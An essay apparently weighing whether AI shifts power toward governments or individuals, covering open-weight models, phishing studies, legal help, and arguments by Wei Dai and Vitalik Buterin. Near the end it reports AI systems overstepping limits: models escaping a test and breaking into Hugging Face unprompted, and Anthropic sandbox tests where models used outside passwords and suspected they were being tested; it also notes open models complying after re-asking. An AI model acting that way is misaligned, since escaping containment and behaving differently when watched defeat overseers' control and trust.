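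Running the largest models privately is expensive. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 700 billion parameters fills 350 gigabytes of memory, more than almost any home computer has, while one with 27 billion needs about 14 gigabytes. The programmer Simon Willison reported running a model of the smaller size, Qwen 3.8, on his laptop in November 2026 (Willison (2026)). A journalist could do the same, but a model of that size generally does worse on hard tasks than the large open models, which are months behind the best closed ones.

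The delay matters more when two sides compete, because the side with the weaker model may lose. A laptop model that could spot every fraudulent message written in 2025 might miss those written by a newer model in 2026. But a model that can explain a tenancy agreement still explains it just as well after a better one is released.

The owner doesn't control how the model was trained, either. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, an earlier Chinese model, wrote worse code when requests mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Serious flaws appeared in 19 per cent of its programs when the prompt mentioned no such subject, and in about 27 per cent when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an unintended effect of training, but a Tibetan organisation using the model to protect its website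 would be in danger whether or not the effect was intended.

Attackers benefit from the same freedoms. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks but usually complied when asked again. People with a copy can also retrain it to stop refusing. When Anthropic learned in 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, it closed the accounts and warned the victims. Nobody could have done that if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers.

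Restricting the best models can also leave honest defenders worse off than criminals. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's August figures support their complaint, since Daybreak Blue completed only 2 per cent of the advanced requests. Many of those requests were for exploits, though, and a defender can often fix a flaw without writing one.

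### A personal assistant against fraud and lawsuits

A personal assistant is an AI model that reads someone's messages and documents and advises her or acts for her. The strongest evidence that it could help concerns fraud. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Fredrik Heiding and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 101 volunteers. Ordinary junk emails got 12 per cent of recipients to click a link, while personalised phishing emails got 54 per cent, whether written automatically by AI or by human experts. But the researchers also asked language models to judge emails, and the best model identified well over 90 per cent of the phishing emails with few false alarms.

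Cheap models made both email fraud and its detection easier. An assistant that read every email would have caught most of the fraudulent ones, whereas volunteers who judged them for themselves clicked on half. The deception was fairly simple, however, and a criminal could test each email against popular assistants until one got through.

To do this job, an assistant has to read nearly everything its user receives. If it runs on a company's servers, it creates the kind of record that encryption was meant to prevent. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence for newspapers suing the company. Users had no say in the order, which ended in September. An assistant that runs on the phone avoids this problem. Google, for example, sells phones with a small model that checks calls for signs of fraud without sending the audio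 to Google.

Whoever runs an assistant can also use it to influence its users. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company said that somebody had changed Grok's instructions without permission. Users noticed this clumsy change within hours, but they might never notice if an assistant slightly favored one political party. People who run an open-weight model themselves control its instructions, though its makers may have given it a bias before release.

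The value of AI against legal threats is harder to judge. A rich person can sue a critic mainly to use up her money, and many people give in because they can't pay a lawyer to read the claim. An AI assistant can explain the claim, find the deadline and draft an answer for a few cents. But it can also invent court cases. By late 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued hundreds of legal decisions around the world that dealt with false citations or other material made up by AI. The rich person can also use AI to send many more threats for the same money. Still, the gain is probably greater for someone who would otherwise have had no help.

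Legal help from an AI assistant is most useful where judges are independent. In Uganda or Iran, an arrested protester can learn her rights from an assistant, but the court may ignore them.

### The case that AI favours incumbents

Incumbents are those who already hold power, especially governments and the firms allied with them. Few companies can afford the computing power to train the strongest models, and using them at scale is also expensive. Searching Linux for flaws cost $1.2 million, which a government could easily pay but a small opposition group could not. OpenAI reported the flaws, so the spending protected the public, but a security agency could run the same search and tell nobody. Concentrated computing power helps incumbents most when they can keep the flaws they find secret.

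They also get the best models first. AISI's figures suggest that their advantage over users of open-weight models lasts 4 to 7 months. Their advantage over other companies may be even shorter, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026. Even a short advantage could matter politically, because a ruler who wanted to read opposition leaders' messages before an election would need it for only a week or two.

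*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), by the computer engineer Wei Dai, gives a more general reason to expect power to concentrate. Companies gain from growing, but the difficulty of coordinating large groups of people eventually limits their size. Ten people form 45 pairs who might misunderstand or deceive each other, and a hundred people form 4,950. Managers have to watch workers, and departments compete. If copies of one AI did all the work and all pursued their owner's goals, most of these problems would disappear. Dai thinks a country could then outcompete others by putting its whole economy under one such AI, perhaps one serving a single leader.

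This is the economic counterpart of the danger that a ruler with loyal machines no longer needs willing soldiers. It depends on AI doing nearly all the work and reliably doing what its owner wants, and neither condition holds yet. People still have to check and repair the thousands of flaws that Mythos finds. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to.

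But the models may be becoming more obedient. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 tests on a deliberately weakened test machine, where the model could solve most of the tasks only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the machine in 39 per cent of the tests, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The newer model also suspected more often that it was in a test, so it may behave differently elsewhere. If obedience keeps improving, Dai's argument will be stronger.

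His argument about manipulation appeared a year earlier, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). A developer can train an AI to manipulate people by measuring whether they believe or do what the developer wants. Training an AI to defend people is much harder, because someone must first decide which attempts to change their minds are manipulation and which are useful information.

The phishing study only partly supports this. The attack had an easily measured goal, getting a click, and AI was good at it. But the defence worked too, because there was a fact to check, namely whether the sender was who he claimed to be. Political persuasion can rarely be tested this way. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of conversations with 19 language models on the political views of almost 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also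 tended to make them less accurate.

A fact-checking assistant could answer some of those false claims. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) found that a conversation with a language model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average for at least two months. But an assistant can't correct an argument that uses only true facts and omits inconvenient ones unless it decides which omitted facts its user should hear. A government that controlled the most popular assistant could make that decision for most of the country. Dai's asymmetry therefore looks weak for fraud and much stronger for slow changes in what people value.

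### The case that AI favours individuals

Prices have been falling quickly. A job that cost $100 with Mythos Preview in April would cost $32 with Mythos 5.2, if it used the same number of tokens. If prices kept falling at that rate, a university or a newspaper might soon be able to afford a search that only a government could afford this year. But lower prices don't help people the company refuses to serve, and governments can use the savings to run more searches. Lower prices help individuals most with tasks that need only a limited amount of work, such as reading one lease or keeping one phone safe.

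People can get around the refusal by using openly released models. The shrinking gap that AISI measured suggests that the best models' skills now spread within months without a law requiring it. But this depends on a few companies, many of them Chinese, continuing to give away models that are expensive to train. A government could also forbid new releases, though it couldn't recall models already released.

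Vitalik Buterin argues in *Balance of power* (December 2025) that societies should not leave this to chance. He fears the state, large companies and the mob. He says none of them could grow without limit in the past because large organisations were clumsy, and their knowledge leaked out as employees left and competitors copied their products. Like Dai, he thinks automation reduces this clumsiness. Less knowledge leaks out when a company lets people use a product but not inspect or alter it.

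Buterin proposes forcing technology to spread. The European Union's rule that phones must share a standard charging port does this to a small extent, as do bans on non-compete agreements. Some open-source licences require anyone who distributes an improved version to publish the code. Buterin also suggests taxing products according to how closed they are, and making it easier to build tools that work with a company's product without its permission. He expects the spread of power to create more potential attackers, so he wants d/acc's defences alongside it.

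The access programmes for Mythos and Astra illustrate his worry. A bank can use the model, but it can't inspect the parameters, keep a copy or stop the owner from withdrawing it. Yet a law that made Anthropic publish Mythos Preview in April would have given the model to attackers while thousands of flaws were still unpatched. Requiring companies to publish a model a year after its release would reduce this conflict, because defenders would have a head start and the advantage of incumbents would end on a known date. The old phone in the table would still be vulnerable even after ten years, so such a law would also need to make manufacturers provide patches for longer.

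Someone would have to enforce Buterin's proposal, most obviously a government. In June 2026 the American government restricted two models, and by the time it lifted the restrictions, Anthropic had offered it more early access. A government that benefits from exclusive access to models has little reason to make companies share them with its critics. The proposal is therefore most plausible where courts and voters can already make a government act against its own interest, or where one country forces another's companies to open up, as the European Union did with Apple's charging port.

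In 2026 Buterin also described a more modest aim. Guavy's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Raises Concerns Over Global Trends and Blockchain's Impact* summarises his call for "sanctuary technologies", free and open-source tools for communicating, working together and managing money despite outside pressure. He calls the goal "de-totalization", or reducing the chance that any single power gains total control. An open-weight model on a laptop fits this description. Its owner could still get advice, read foreign news in translation and check her own code after the government had blocked every commercial AI service, though the model wouldn't let her match the government's hacking or surveillance.
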